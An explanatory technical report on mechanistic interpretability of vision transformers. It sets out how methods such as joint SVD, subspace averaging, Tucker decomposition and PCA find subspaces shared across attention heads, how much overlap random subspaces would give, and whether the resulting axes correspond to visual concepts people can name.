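# Shared subspaces of attention heads in vision models, and whether their axes match visual concepts people can name

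## Attention heads, subspaces and directions in a vision transformer

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and updates those lists layer by layer until one of them can serve as a summary of the whole image. Information passes between the squares only through attention heads, and a large model has several hundred of them. Each head works inside a small part, or subspace, of the numbers available to it. Several methods can find a subspace that many heads share and return a set of axes for it. Researchers who study how these networks work want to know whether such axes correspond to visual properties that people can name, such as "striped" or "red". If they do, a person could use them to see which properties a network relies on, and perhaps switch off one it should not rely on.

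### One image through the network

The basic design of the vision transformer comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). One example is ViT-L/14, the largest size of vision transformer that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch holds 588 numbers (196 pixels in three colour channels), which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The network then adds a learned vector that depends only on the patch's position, because nothing else in the input records it.

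The network adds one more vector to these 256, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image and starts with the same value for every image. Its value after the last layer is the network's representation of the image. All 257 vectors are called tokens.

ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, each with two steps. An attention step moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then transforms each token on its own. Each step computes a vector for each token and adds it to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of language models. Researchers also use the term for vision models.

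The final class token is the sum of its starting value and one contribution from every step of every layer. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used this to replace the direct contributions of all the MLPs in a ViT-L/14 with their averages over many images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the direct contributions of the early attention layers in the same way also changed accuracy little, but replacing those of the last four attention layers reduced it drastically. The test covers only direct contributions, so an early layer may still matter a great deal through what later layers do with its output. Even so, the results explain why most attempts to name directions in these models concentrate on the last few layers.

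### What a head does

Each attention step in ViT-L/14 consists of 16 heads that run in parallel. Ordinary code joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. If one cuts that matrix into 16 blocks, one per head, the same calculation becomes a sum:

MHA(X) = Σ_h A_h X W_VO,h

Here MHA stands for multi-head attention and h runs over the heads. X holds the residual stream as a table with one row per token and 1,024 columns. The formula leaves out constant bias terms and layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each step. Elhage and colleagues set out this form for language models, and the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* derives it line by line for CLIP, the image-and-text model described below. The formula involves no approximation, so one can study each head by itself.

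The attention pattern, A_h, multiplies X from the left and mixes its rows. Its entry for tokens i and j is the weight on information moving from token j to token i. The value-output matrix, W_VO,h, multiplies X from the right and acts on the contents of each row. It determines which information the head copies and where in the residual stream it ends up. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch that shows an apple. The attention pattern determines how much of that patch reaches the class token, and the value-output matrix determines whether the information that reaches it is the apple's redness.

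A third matrix, the query-key matrix W_QK, produces the attention pattern. For each pair of tokens, the head computes the score x_i W_QK x_jᵀ and divides it by the square root of the head's width. It then applies softmax to each row of scores, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The pattern therefore changes with every image. The value-output matrix stays fixed after training, so a researcher can analyse it without running the network on any images. However, this matrix shows only what a head *can* write. Gentile and colleagues point out that how much the head writes on a given image also depends on the attention pattern and on whether the attended patches contain anything for the head to pick up.

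A head "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it by matrix multiplication. W_VO,h is the product of a 1,024 by 64 value matrix and a 64 by 1,024 output matrix. The head first reduces each token to 64 numbers, then uses them as coefficients to combine 64 fixed vectors, the rows of its output matrix. Every output is a mixture of these same 64 vectors, whatever the image or attention pattern, so the head can write only into a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream. Reading is limited in the same way, so 960 of the 1,024 dimensions have no effect on what the head copies.

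Researchers chose a head width of 64 for computational reasons. Dosovitskiy and colleagues set head width to the width of the model divided by the number of heads, which keeps the amount of computation constant. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) gave the largest version of their image-only model 24 heads of width 64 rather than 16 heads of width 88, because graphics processors work most efficiently with multiples of 64. They saw no significant difference in accuracy. The size of a head's subspace therefore doesn't indicate how many visual properties the head deals with.

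Within one layer, the heads' 16 subspaces of 64 dimensions add up to exactly 1,024, so the heads could in principle divide the stream between them with no overlap. Over 24 layers there are 384 heads, too many for all their subspaces to be separate. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads can easily write to disjoint subspaces and so avoid interacting, but they also expected the stream's dimensions to be in very high demand. Because some overlap is unavoidable, a finding of overlap is interesting only when it exceeds what random subspaces would give.

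### Subspaces and their axes

On a flat sheet of paper with one point marked as the origin, a vector is an arrow from the origin. The sheet has two dimensions. Any straight line through the origin is a one-dimensional subspace, because adding two arrows on the line, or stretching one of them, gives another arrow on the line. A basis is a smallest set of arrows that can be scaled and added to produce every other arrow. Two arrows at right angles form a basis for the sheet. Projecting a point onto a line through the origin means dropping a perpendicular from the point to the line. The distance from the origin to the foot of that perpendicular measures how much of the line's direction the point contains. The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions its outputs fill, so a matrix that sends every point of the sheet onto a single line has rank one. The matrix W_VO,h has rank at most 64.

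Now draw a circle of radius one around the origin and apply a matrix to every point on it. The circle becomes an ellipse (or, if the matrix has rank one, a flat line segment). The singular value decomposition is a description of that ellipse. The directions of its long and short half-axes, always perpendicular, are the writing directions of the matrix; their lengths are the singular values; and the arrows on the original circle that land on them, also perpendicular to each other, are the reading directions. For a head the decomposition has up to 64 terms, and it splits what the head does to a token x into separate channels:

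x W_VO = Σ_i σ_i (x · u_i) v_i

Each term measures how much of the reading direction u_i the token contains, multiplies this by the singular value σ_i, and adds the result to the stream along the writing direction v_i. By convention, the strongest channel comes first. When naming an axis, it matters that the choice of positive end is arbitrary, because reversing both u_i and v_i leaves the sum unchanged.

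The same subspace can have many sets of axes, not all of which match concepts people can name. Suppose that in a two-dimensional subspace the east direction stands for red and the north direction for striped. A patch with coordinates 3 and 1 is very red and slightly striped. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same patch has coordinates of about 2.8 and 1.4. The first new axis measures red plus striped, and the second measures red minus striped. The subspace still contains the same points, the patch is just as far from the origin, and any measure of how much of the heads' output falls inside the subspace stays the same. But the new axes no longer match concepts that people would name. A result about a subspace therefore does not carry over to its axes. Here, a direction is any unit vector in the stream, and an axis is one of the directions that a method returns as a basis.

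The singular value decomposition produces perpendicular axes ordered by strength, without regard to what they mean. If two singular values are equal, the ellipse is a circle, and any perpendicular pair of axes works equally well. There is also no obvious reason for the directions of visual properties to be perpendicular to each other. The directions for red and orange, for example, are probably fairly close together.

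The stream's raw coordinates are no better guide. Elhage and colleagues note that the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. This holds only approximately in real models, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the 1,024 numbers and so deletes one direction. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* removes that direction from the weights before any analysis. A head's singular vectors avoid the problem because they rotate with the stream, so they do not depend on the choice of coordinates. This makes them reasonable candidates for concepts, but hardly more than that.

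### From a direction to a word

In this report, a concept is a visual property that people can name and can recognise in new images, such as a colour, a texture, an object or a place. This excludes any mixture of edges and contrasts that a network may depend on but no language has a word for. People usually judge a label for an axis by whether it seems to suit the ten images with the largest projection on that axis, but here the label must also help a person pick out the eleventh.

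How one can match a vector to a word depends on how the model learned. CLIP, by Radford and colleagues, learned from 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. Its image and text networks each end in a linear map into a common space, which has 768 dimensions for ViT-L/14. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of each image with its own text and lowers it for the mismatched pairs in the batch. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without text. A student network had to match the output of a teacher, a slowly updated average of the student's past versions, on different crops of the same image and on patches hidden from the student. Supervised models learn to predict labels from a fixed list, which ranged from 1,000 to 21,000 classes in the experiments of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. Of these three types, only the CLIP type has a text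 network that shares a space with the image network. One can therefore send a direction from its residual stream through the same linear map as the class token and measure the angle to the vector for "red background" or any other phrase. With a supervised model, one can at most compare the direction with the model's class labels. Radford and colleagues remark that the common 1,000-class version of ImageNet labels only common nouns, which leaves out "red" and "striped".

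Comparing directions with phrases needs a correction even in CLIP, because image vectors and text vectors cluster in separate regions of the common space. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* therefore subtracts the average image vector from the projected directions and the average text vector from the phrases. The image average comes from a large photo collection, which is a small exception to the paper's description of its method as data-free.

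Directions in the other models can be linked to words indirectly. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) fitted linear maps from the components of several models, including DINOv2, into CLIP's space. In *DINOv2 Meets Text*, Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) called self-supervised features "not readily aligned with language" and trained a text network to fit a frozen DINOv2. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni (2025) also added alignment with text to the newer model after its main training. All of these methods put a second learned component between the direction and the word, and that component may influence the name. A model without text can still have recognisable axes. When Oquab and colleagues computed the main axes of variation among DINOv2's patches in groups of related images, the first three matched the same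 parts of objects across images, despite changes of pose and style.

### The question in two parts

The first part is whether many heads read from or write to a common low-dimensional subspace more than expected by chance. This is a geometrical question that researchers can answer by measuring weights or activations, without human judgement. The second part is whether the axes of that subspace mean anything to people. Finding a shared subspace does not answer this. Naming the axes of single heads does not answer it either, because decomposing many heads together gives new axes that may not match those of any one head. Published work has mostly treated the two parts separately, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes the interaction between heads as underexplored.

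There are roughly three views on whether the axes of a shared subspace match concepts people can name. The most optimistic is that the axes themselves are concepts, as Gentile and colleagues report for many singular vectors of single heads in CLIP. A more guarded view is that the concepts lie inside the subspace but not along its axes, so finding them requires a further rotation or more directions than the subspace has dimensions. The third is that much of what heads share may have no name in any basis, for instance because it mixes what a patch shows with where the patch is. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) aims to separate these two kinds of information.

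## How a subspace common to many heads is computed

Deciding between these three views requires computing the axes, and different methods can return different axes from the same network. One method joins the heads' weight matrices into one large matrix and decomposes it. Another averages the heads' subspaces and ignores how strongly each head acts within its own. Tucker decomposition fits one set of reading axes and one set of writing axes to all the heads together. Principal component analysis is applied to the heads' outputs on a set of images, and finds the directions along which those outputs vary most.

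These methods all form a square matrix for each head (1,024 by 1,024 in ViT-L/14), add the matrices together, and take the leading eigenvectors of the sum. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The methods differ mainly in what each head contributes to the sum.

### Which weights to compare

A head's value matrix W_V and output matrix W_O are not unique. If we take any invertible 64 by 64 matrix R, replace W_V with W_V R, and replace W_O with R⁻¹W_O, the product stays the same:

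(W_V R)(R⁻¹ W_O) = W_V W_O

The head still copies the same information to the same place. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that only the product can be identified from what the head does. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) identifies which weight changes leave a whole attention step unchanged. Its theorem suggests that, in practice, each head's query-key and value-output products completely characterise the step.

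The simplest choice of R is a scale factor, a case that *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes. Suppose we multiply one head's W_V by 10 and divide its W_O by 10. The network's behaviour doesn't change, but in a sum of the matrices W_V W_Vᵀ over all heads, this head now counts a hundred times as much as before. Rescaling could therefore make any head dominate a comparison of raw value matrices. The value-output matrix W_VO, the product of W_V and W_O, doesn't have this problem. A method that uses only the subspace spanned by the columns of W_V also avoids it, because R changes the columns but not their span.

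Layer normalisation causes a similar ambiguity. After centring and rescaling a token, it multiplies each of the 1,024 coordinates by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Doubling the weight and bias of one coordinate and halving the matching row of every query, key and value matrix in the layer would leave the network unchanged. Before decomposing single heads in CLIP, Gentile and colleagues therefore multiply the learned weights into the heads' matrices, so that the matrices apply directly to the residual stream. They also subtract the mean from each column of the reading matrices and from each row of the writing matrices, to remove the direction that layer normalisation deletes. Otherwise, heads could seem to share a direction that no later layer can read. They leave out the rescaling of each token because it changes only the token's length.

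This preparation matters more for comparisons between heads in different layers. All the heads in a layer use the same normalisation weights, so as long as none of these is zero, including them changes the angles between the heads' reading subspaces but can't create or destroy an intersection. Each layer has its own weights, however, so comparing unprepared matrices across layers can hide a direction that heads share or make them appear to share one that they don't.

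### Stacking the weight matrices

The most direct method comes from work on making language models use less memory. While generating text, a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and this store grows with the length of the text. Chang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Palu*, compress it with what they call joint-head low-rank decomposition. For the value matrices of the n heads in a layer, the steps are:

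1. Place the matrices side by side: W_joint = [W_1, W_2, …, W_n].
2. Take the singular value decomposition and keep the r largest singular values: W_joint ≈ U_r Σ_r V_rᵀ.
3. Split the result into A = U_r Σ_r^½ and B = Σ_r^½ V_rᵀ.

The matrix A reduces a token to r numbers, which the model stores once for all heads. B contains a separate block for each head, which turns these r numbers back into that head's values. The columns of U_r are directions in the residual stream, and they are the axes of the shared subspace. They are also the leading eigenvectors of

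W_joint W_jointᵀ = Σ_h W_h W_hᵀ

so each head contributes its own matrix multiplied by its transpose.

To study what heads do, rather than to save memory, one would use the value-output matrices instead. Placing them side by side gives reading axes, the eigenvectors of Σ_h W_VO,h W_VO,hᵀ. Stacking them vertically gives writing axes, the eigenvectors of Σ_h W_VO,hᵀ W_VO,h. With only one head, the reading and writing axes are that head's own singular vectors.

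The joint decomposition finds the r-dimensional subspace that preserves the most of the heads' total squared weight. Chang and colleagues also tried decomposing each head separately, which noticeably reduced accuracy. They suggest that this may be because separate decompositions miss information common to several heads. Decomposing all heads together was more accurate, but for the same total size, rebuilding the keys and values takes n times as much computation. They chose to decompose heads in groups, which halved the memory while keeping accuracy high in several language models. The resulting axes are shared only by heads in the same group.

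A direction can rank highly in this decomposition without being shared, because a single head with very large weights along it is enough.

### Averaging the subspaces

To prevent strong heads from dominating, one can discard strength altogether. Let V_h be a 1,024 by 64 matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the writing subspace of head h. The matrix P_h = V_h V_hᵀ then projects any vector onto that subspace. The average over H heads is

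P̄ = (1/H) Σ_h P_h

and its K leading eigenvectors span the average subspace. This is a standard construction in general mathematics, which *Rapid Grassmannian Averaging with Chebyshev Polynomials* (2024) sets out without reference to attention heads.

The method maximises overlap. *Extrinsic Methods for Coding and Dictionary Learning on Grassmann Manifolds* (2014) defines the distance between two subspaces as the size of the difference between their projection matrices, and shows that the average has the smallest total squared distance to the subspaces it averages. For a K-dimensional subspace with projection matrix P,

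‖P − P_h‖² = K + 64 − 2 tr(P P_h)

where the norm squares and adds all the entries of a matrix, and tr, the trace, is the sum of its diagonal entries. The last term measures the overlap between the two subspaces, so the smallest total distance means the largest total overlap. *The Flag Median and FlagIRLS* (2022) describes another way to get the same answer, which is to place the matrices V_h side by side and take a singular value decomposition. This is the joint decomposition from before, with every singular value of every head set to one. It also works for subspaces of different dimensions, so one could include only the strongest channels of each head.

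A small example shows how this works. Suppose the residual stream has four dimensions, with perpendicular unit vectors e1, e2, e3 and e4, and there are three heads. The first writes to the subspace spanned by e1 and e2, the second to that spanned by e1 and e3, and the third to that spanned by e1 and e4. Each projection matrix has ones on the diagonal for the two dimensions that the head uses and zeros everywhere else:

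P_1 = diag(1, 1, 0, 0)

P_2 = diag(1, 0, 1, 0)

P_3 = diag(1, 0, 0, 1)

P̄ = diag(1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

The eigenvalue is 1 for e1, which all three heads share, and 1/3 for each of the other three directions, each used by only one head. Together the heads span all four dimensions, so their combined span would not show that e1 is shared.

The eigenvalue of an axis is the average, over all heads, of the squared length of the axis's projection onto the head's subspace. It equals 1 only if every head's subspace contains the axis. Intermediate values are ambiguous. For example, an eigenvalue of 1/2 could mean that the axis lies in half of the heads' subspaces and is orthogonal to the other half, or that it lies at 45 degrees to every head's subspace. Telling these cases apart requires computing the projection for each head separately.

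The eigenvalues always add up to the average dimension of the subspaces, which is 2 in the example and 64 in ViT-L/14. The average eigenvalue in ViT-L/14 is therefore 1/16. Even random subspaces produce some eigenvalues larger than this, so an eigenvalue above 1/16 is not by itself evidence of sharing.

### What happens when one head is stronger

Suppose the first head writes along e2 with strength 10, while every other channel in the example has strength 1. The joint decomposition sums squared strengths, which gives 3 for e1 and 100 for e2. Its leading writing axis is now e2, although only one head writes along it.

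A compromise is to scale each head's matrix to the same overall size before adding. The first head's squared strengths then change from 1 and 100 to 1/101 and 100/101, while those of every other head become 1/2 and 1/2. The table shows the resulting eigenvalues.

| | e1 | e2 | e3 | e4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint decomposition | 3 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint decomposition, heads scaled to equal size | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
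| Average of projection matrices | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Scaling narrowly puts e1 back in first place. It gives each head the same total weight, but a head that concentrates nearly all of this weight in one direction can still push that direction up the ranking. Averaging projection matrices avoids this, but it counts a head's weakest channel as much as its strongest, even if the weakest has almost no effect on the stream.

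Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses the compromise in a study of language models. Wang measures how well one component can read what another writes with the coefficient

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix with which the first component writes and R the matrix with which the second reads. Dividing by the size of both matrices removes the effect of scale, but within each matrix, strong directions still count for more than weak ones. To find a subspace common to all heads, Wang divides each head's contribution by its trace before adding. Deleting the two-dimensional subspace that resulted destroyed 82–96% of the ability to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, in six language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The subspace was also different from the one that principal component analysis of the models' activations returned. The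 result shows that pooling weights can find a subspace that matters to a model, and that the choice of method affects which subspace one finds. It comes from language models, and Wang did not set out to name the axes.

### Tucker decomposition

The methods so far treat the reading side and the writing side separately. Tucker decomposition handles both at once. One stacks the heads' value-output matrices like sheets of paper to form a three-dimensional block of numbers (a tensor) and approximates each sheet as

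W_VO,h ≈ P S_h Qᵀ

P holds r reading axes and Q holds r writing axes, and all heads share both. Each head h has its own small r by r matrix S_h, called the core, which determines how the head connects the reading axes to the writing axes.

Koike-Akino, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LatentLLM*, give a procedure for query-key matrices and note that value-output matrices can be treated in the same way. Leaving out the weighting by activations that they add, the steps are:

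1. Compute a first set of reading axes, the leading eigenvectors of Σ_h W_VO,h W_VO,hᵀ.
2. Hold P fixed and compute the writing axes Q, the leading eigenvectors of Σ_h W_VO,hᵀ P Pᵀ W_VO,h.
3. Hold Q fixed and recompute the reading axes P, the leading eigenvectors of Σ_h W_VO,h Q Qᵀ W_VO,hᵀ.
4. Repeat the last two steps for a set number of rounds, then compute each core as S_h = Pᵀ W_VO,h Q.

The method starts with the joint decomposition. Later steps adjust each set of axes to the other, so that the final reading axes give more weight to information that the heads write into the shared writing subspace. Like the joint decomposition, the method optimises reconstruction.

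In one layer of ViT-L/14, the value and output matrices of the 16 heads contain about 2.1 million numbers. With r = 128, the two sets of axes and the 16 cores would contain about 524,000, a quarter as many.

The cores make the axes harder to name. In the singular value decomposition of a single head, each reading direction is paired with one writing direction. In a Tucker decomposition, the core S_h is usually not diagonal, so a token's amount of one reading axis affects several writing axes, and in a different way for each head. Even if a reading axis corresponds to "striped", the heads may not write information about stripes along any single axis.

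In *Tucker Attention*, Klein, Kusch and colleagues (2026) tested this structure on vision transformers as well as language models. They also built the cores as mixtures of a smaller number of common cores. Starting from trained vision transformers, they replaced the attention weights with low-rank approximations and continued training on image classification. Their version used almost ten times fewer attention parameters than two established ways of sharing keys and values between heads, with similar accuracy on ImageNet. Reducing the number of reading and writing axes worked better than reducing the common cores to one or two. This suggests that heads can share axes as long as they can use them differently. The experiment shows that a vision transformer can work with shared axes. It leaves open whether the original heads already shared them, because the networks were trained further after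 the axes were imposed.

*TensorLLM* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead stacks the separate query, key, value and output matrices of each head in a language model. It then fits axes common to all heads in a layer, with a core for each head. One set of axes describes a head's internal coordinates, the numbers it reduces each token to. As shown earlier with the matrix R, these coordinates are arbitrary, and R can differ between heads. The method can therefore give different shared axes for two networks that behave identically.

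Gu and colleagues conjecture that the shared subspace contains information related to reasoning. Compressing one layer at a time raised accuracy for all three of their language models on all four tests. For example, GPT-J's accuracy at judging factual claims rose from 50.2% to 58.9%. But the best settings differed from test to test, and the models' loss, which is higher when they give the correct answer less probability, sometimes rose sharply. For Llama 2 on one question-answering test, the loss rose from 3.15 to 9.80 while accuracy rose from 16.5% to 18.4%. Without a comparison with the same number of random axes, it's hard to know how much of the gain comes from what heads share rather than from compression in general.

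### Principal component analysis of head outputs

Principal component analysis uses the heads' outputs on real images, which can't be determined from the weights alone. Researchers run the network on a set of images and record the vector that each head adds to each token. They then pool the vectors from all heads, subtract the mean, and find the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

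Before subtracting the mean, the sum for one image is

Σ_h O_hᵀ O_h = Σ_h W_VO,hᵀ (A_h X)ᵀ (A_h X) W_VO,h

where O_h = A_h X W_VO,h is the table of outputs of head h, with one row per token. The middle part describes the information that the attention pattern delivers to the head. If this information were equally strong in every direction, and equally so for every head, the formula would reduce to the joint decomposition on the writing side.

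Koike-Akino and colleagues use a closely related idea to compress language models and models that combine images and text. They preserve a weight matrix W's outputs on sample inputs X by minimising the average of ‖WX − ŴX‖² instead of ‖W − Ŵ‖², where Ŵ is the compressed matrix. To do this, they multiply W by the square root of a matrix that describes how the inputs are distributed, then take an ordinary singular value decomposition. For a single matrix, the resulting writing axes are the principal components of its outputs, computed without subtracting the mean. They found that compressing value and output matrices jointly in this way worked no better than compressing them separately, which they attribute to their method leaving out the attention pattern.

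Principal component analysis maximises variance, so one head with highly variable outputs can determine the leading axis, as in the joint decomposition. Pooling the heads' separate outputs gives a different result from analysing their sum. If two heads write opposite amounts along the same direction, those amounts cancel in the sum, but the pooled data still show that both heads use the direction.

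The results also depend on the choice of images and tokens. In a collection of animal photographs, a direction for printed text would show little variance even if many heads could write to it. A layer of ViT-L/14 produces 4,112 head output vectors per image, of which only 16 belong to the class token. Pooling them all will produce axes that mostly describe what heads write to patches, although CLIP's final representation comes from the class token.

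### Other choices that change the answer

Two heads can share the subspace they read from without sharing the one they write to, and vice versa. "Shared" could also mean that one head writes to a subspace that a later head reads from, which Wang's coefficient measures. For matching axes to words in CLIP, the writing side of the last few layers is the most convenient, because these outputs go almost directly into the joint image-text space. The same methods also apply to query-key matrices, where both sides read, with one reading from the token that receives information and the other from the token that supplies it.

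The compression methods above look for common axes within one layer, while Wang pools all layers. Pooling more layers amounts to a stronger claim about sharing, but it also forces more overlap. The heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 have 4,096 writing dimensions in total, but the stream they write to has only 1,024, so some of those dimensions must overlap.

**Subtracting the mean.** The mean over images and tokens, which is separate from the mean that layer normalisation removes from each token, matters for principal component analysis. If every head adds the same constant amount along e1 for every image, e1 will dominate the results unless this mean is subtracted. Subtraction makes sense for naming concepts, because a constant can't distinguish striped images from plain ones.

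Subtracting the mean over heads removes part of what the heads share. O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026) do this deliberately in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* to measure how much heads differ. They train language models in which all heads in a layer share a key matrix and a value matrix, with a small correction for each head. On their measure, the heads of such a model were almost as diverse as those of an ordinary one (93.5% against 94.0%). Each head still had its own query matrix, which probably explains some of this diversity. Even so, a high diversity score evidently doesn't rule out extensive sharing.

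In one layer of ViT-L/14, the heads' value-output matrices together normally span all 1,024 dimensions, so researchers must choose how many axes to keep to get a low-dimensional shared subspace. Chang and colleagues base the choice on Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, and allow more axes for matrices with a larger share of it. Klein and colleagues choose separate numbers for reading axes, writing axes and common cores. A researcher studying what the heads share might instead keep only the axes whose eigenvalues exceed those of random subspaces.

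Computing more axes does not change the earlier ones in the joint decomposition, the average of projection matrices or principal component analysis, but it may change all of them in a Tucker decomposition fitted by alternating steps. Ties are a problem for every method. In the example with three heads, e2, e3 and e4 have the same eigenvalue, so the second axis of a two-dimensional shared subspace could be any mixture of the three. Eigenvalues in a trained network are rarely exactly equal, but when they are close, a small change in the weights or the data can rotate the axes considerably.

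### What the methods leave out

These methods optimise reconstruction, overlap or variance, none of which measures meaning, and they use no words, labels or human judgements.

Most methods that researchers have applied to many heads come from work on compression, where nobody needs to name the axes. Klein and colleagues call their approach interpretable, by which they mean that it reveals how many dimensions the heads use. Only the subspace matters for compression, so researchers can choose its axes for convenience. Koike-Akino and colleagues point out that a family of changes to the axes leaves the error the same, and they choose one that fills part of a matrix with ones and zeros so that the model has fewer numbers to store.

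Chang and colleagues deliberately mix their axes. The singular value decomposition concentrates large values in the first few axes, which makes the numbers harder to store at low precision, so they apply a Hadamard matrix, a rotation that spreads each axis evenly over all the new ones. This improves the compressed model, but it would also blend any original axis that stood for a concept with the others.

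## Whether heads share more than chance requires

Every method in the previous section would return axes even for a network with random weights. So before interpreting the axes of a shared subspace, we need to know how much heads would overlap by chance, and whether trained heads overlap more than that.

### How much overlap to expect

The 384 heads of ViT-L/14 have 24,576 dimensions in total, but the residual stream has only 1,024, so some overlap is unavoidable.

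With P_h as in the previous section, the overlap of two heads, tr(P_i P_j), is 64 if their writing subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The sum of all 384 projection matrices has 1,024 eigenvalues, which add up to 24,576. The sum of their squares is smallest when every eigenvalue is 24, which gives 1,024 × 24² = 589,824. The sum of squares also equals the total of tr(P_i P_j) over all ordered pairs, including each head paired with itself. The self-pairs contribute 24,576, so the 147,072 ordered pairs of different heads have a total overlap of at least 565,248, or an average of at least 3.84 dimensions per pair.

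Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of ViT-L/14's 1,024-dimensional stream overlap by 4 dimensions on average. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in the stream add up to 1, so each is 1/1,024 on average, and the vector's projection onto a fixed 64-dimensional subspace has an average squared length of 64/1,024. A second head's subspace is spanned by 64 perpendicular unit vectors, so the expected overlap is 64 × 64/1,024 = 4 dimensions. Dividing by 64 gives the random baseline, k/d = 0.0625, where k is the dimension of a head's subspace and d is that of the stream.

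Averaged over the whole network, the overlap can't be more than 4% below chance, however the heads are arranged. Within one layer the minimum is zero, so heads there can overlap much less than random subspaces do. For the last four layers, where most naming work takes place, the minimum is about 3.05 dimensions per pair of heads.

### Measuring the overlap of two heads

Two planes through the origin can share one line and be otherwise perpendicular, or be slightly tilted copies of each other. Principal angles distinguish these cases. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle, up to the kth, is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen.

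Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare heads with the sum of the squared cosines of these angles:

PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i = tr(P P′)

This projection kernel is the overlap calculated above, measured in dimensions. In *Flag Varieties*, Xiao, Sui and Ruan (2026) divide this overlap by k and average it over all pairs of heads in a layer. Their measure, the Frobenius overlap, runs from 0 (all heads perpendicular) to 1 (all heads in the same subspace), and its expected value for random subspaces is k/d.

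Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive the spread of the projection kernel for random subspaces. Its variance is approximately

2k²(d − k)² / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2))

For ViT-L/14 this gives a standard deviation of 0.08 around the mean of 4. If two heads had exactly one direction in common and were otherwise random, their expected overlap would be 1 + 63²/1,023, or about 4.9 dimensions, which is ten standard deviations above chance. Almost any sharing is therefore statistically significant in a space this large, so the important measure is how much the heads share.

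In small spaces, the average overlap can also mislead by hiding a shared axis. In the earlier example with four dimensions and three heads, each pair of heads shared only e1, an overlap of one dimension. Two random planes in four dimensions also overlap by 2 × 2/4 = 1 on average, so the heads' average overlap is no higher than chance even though all three share an axis exactly.

### Trained language models against random subspaces

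In several language models, Xiao and colleagues measured the subspaces from which heads compute their queries. These subspaces belong to the query side of the query-key matrix, which reads from the token that receives information.

| Model | Expected by chance | Measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.083 | 0.188 | 2.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.063 | 0.147 | 2.4 |
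| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.031 | 0.100 | 3.2 |

Heads in the trained models shared more than chance requires in every layer, while those in the untrained copy of GPT-2 small shared exactly the chance amount, so the excess comes from training. In the trained GPT-2 small, the excess grew with depth, from 0.149 in the first layer to 0.234 in the last.

GPT-2 medium is the most useful row because it has the same width, number of layers and number of heads as ViT-L/14. An overlap of 0.147 corresponds to an average of 9.4 shared dimensions per pair of heads, compared with the 4 expected by chance. All 16 heads of a layer would produce this figure if they had about six directions in common and were otherwise random. But five heads with identical subspaces and eleven unrelated ones would produce nearly the same figure (0.141), with no direction common to all 16. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their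 measure can't distinguish a few identical heads from many that partly overlap. Distinguishing them would require the overlaps of individual pairs or the eigenvalues of the average projection matrix.

They suggest weight decay, the common practice of penalising large weights during training, as one possible cause. If the sum of two heads' query matrices A and B is fixed, then

‖A‖² + ‖B‖² = ½‖A + B‖² + ½‖A − B‖²

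and the penalty is lowest when the two matrices are equal. They present this as a toy model, and I think even that is generous: no step of the attention calculation adds the query matrices of two heads, so it's unclear why training would keep the sum fixed.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the distribution of overlaps between heads' subspaces in GPT-2 small with the distribution for random subspaces, for all sixteen pairings of query, key, value and output subspaces. Pairings of the same type, such as queries with queries, differed clearly from chance. So did queries with keys, and the outputs of earlier heads with what later heads read. Value subspaces paired with the output subspaces of other heads were closest to chance. However, the statistic grows whenever the two distributions differ, even if heads overlap less than chance, so by itself it doesn't establish that output subspaces share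 more than chance. The researchers also warn against using the random distribution for significance tests, because even the pairing closest to it had a noticeably different spread.

Their results suggest that heads may share subspaces mainly within groups. They used groups of heads with known functions, such as induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Averaged over the groups and the four pairings of the same type, two heads from the same group overlapped more than two heads not from the same group about 81% of the time. If sharing works this way, each group would have its own subspace, and a method that looks for one subspace common to all heads might return a mixture of them.

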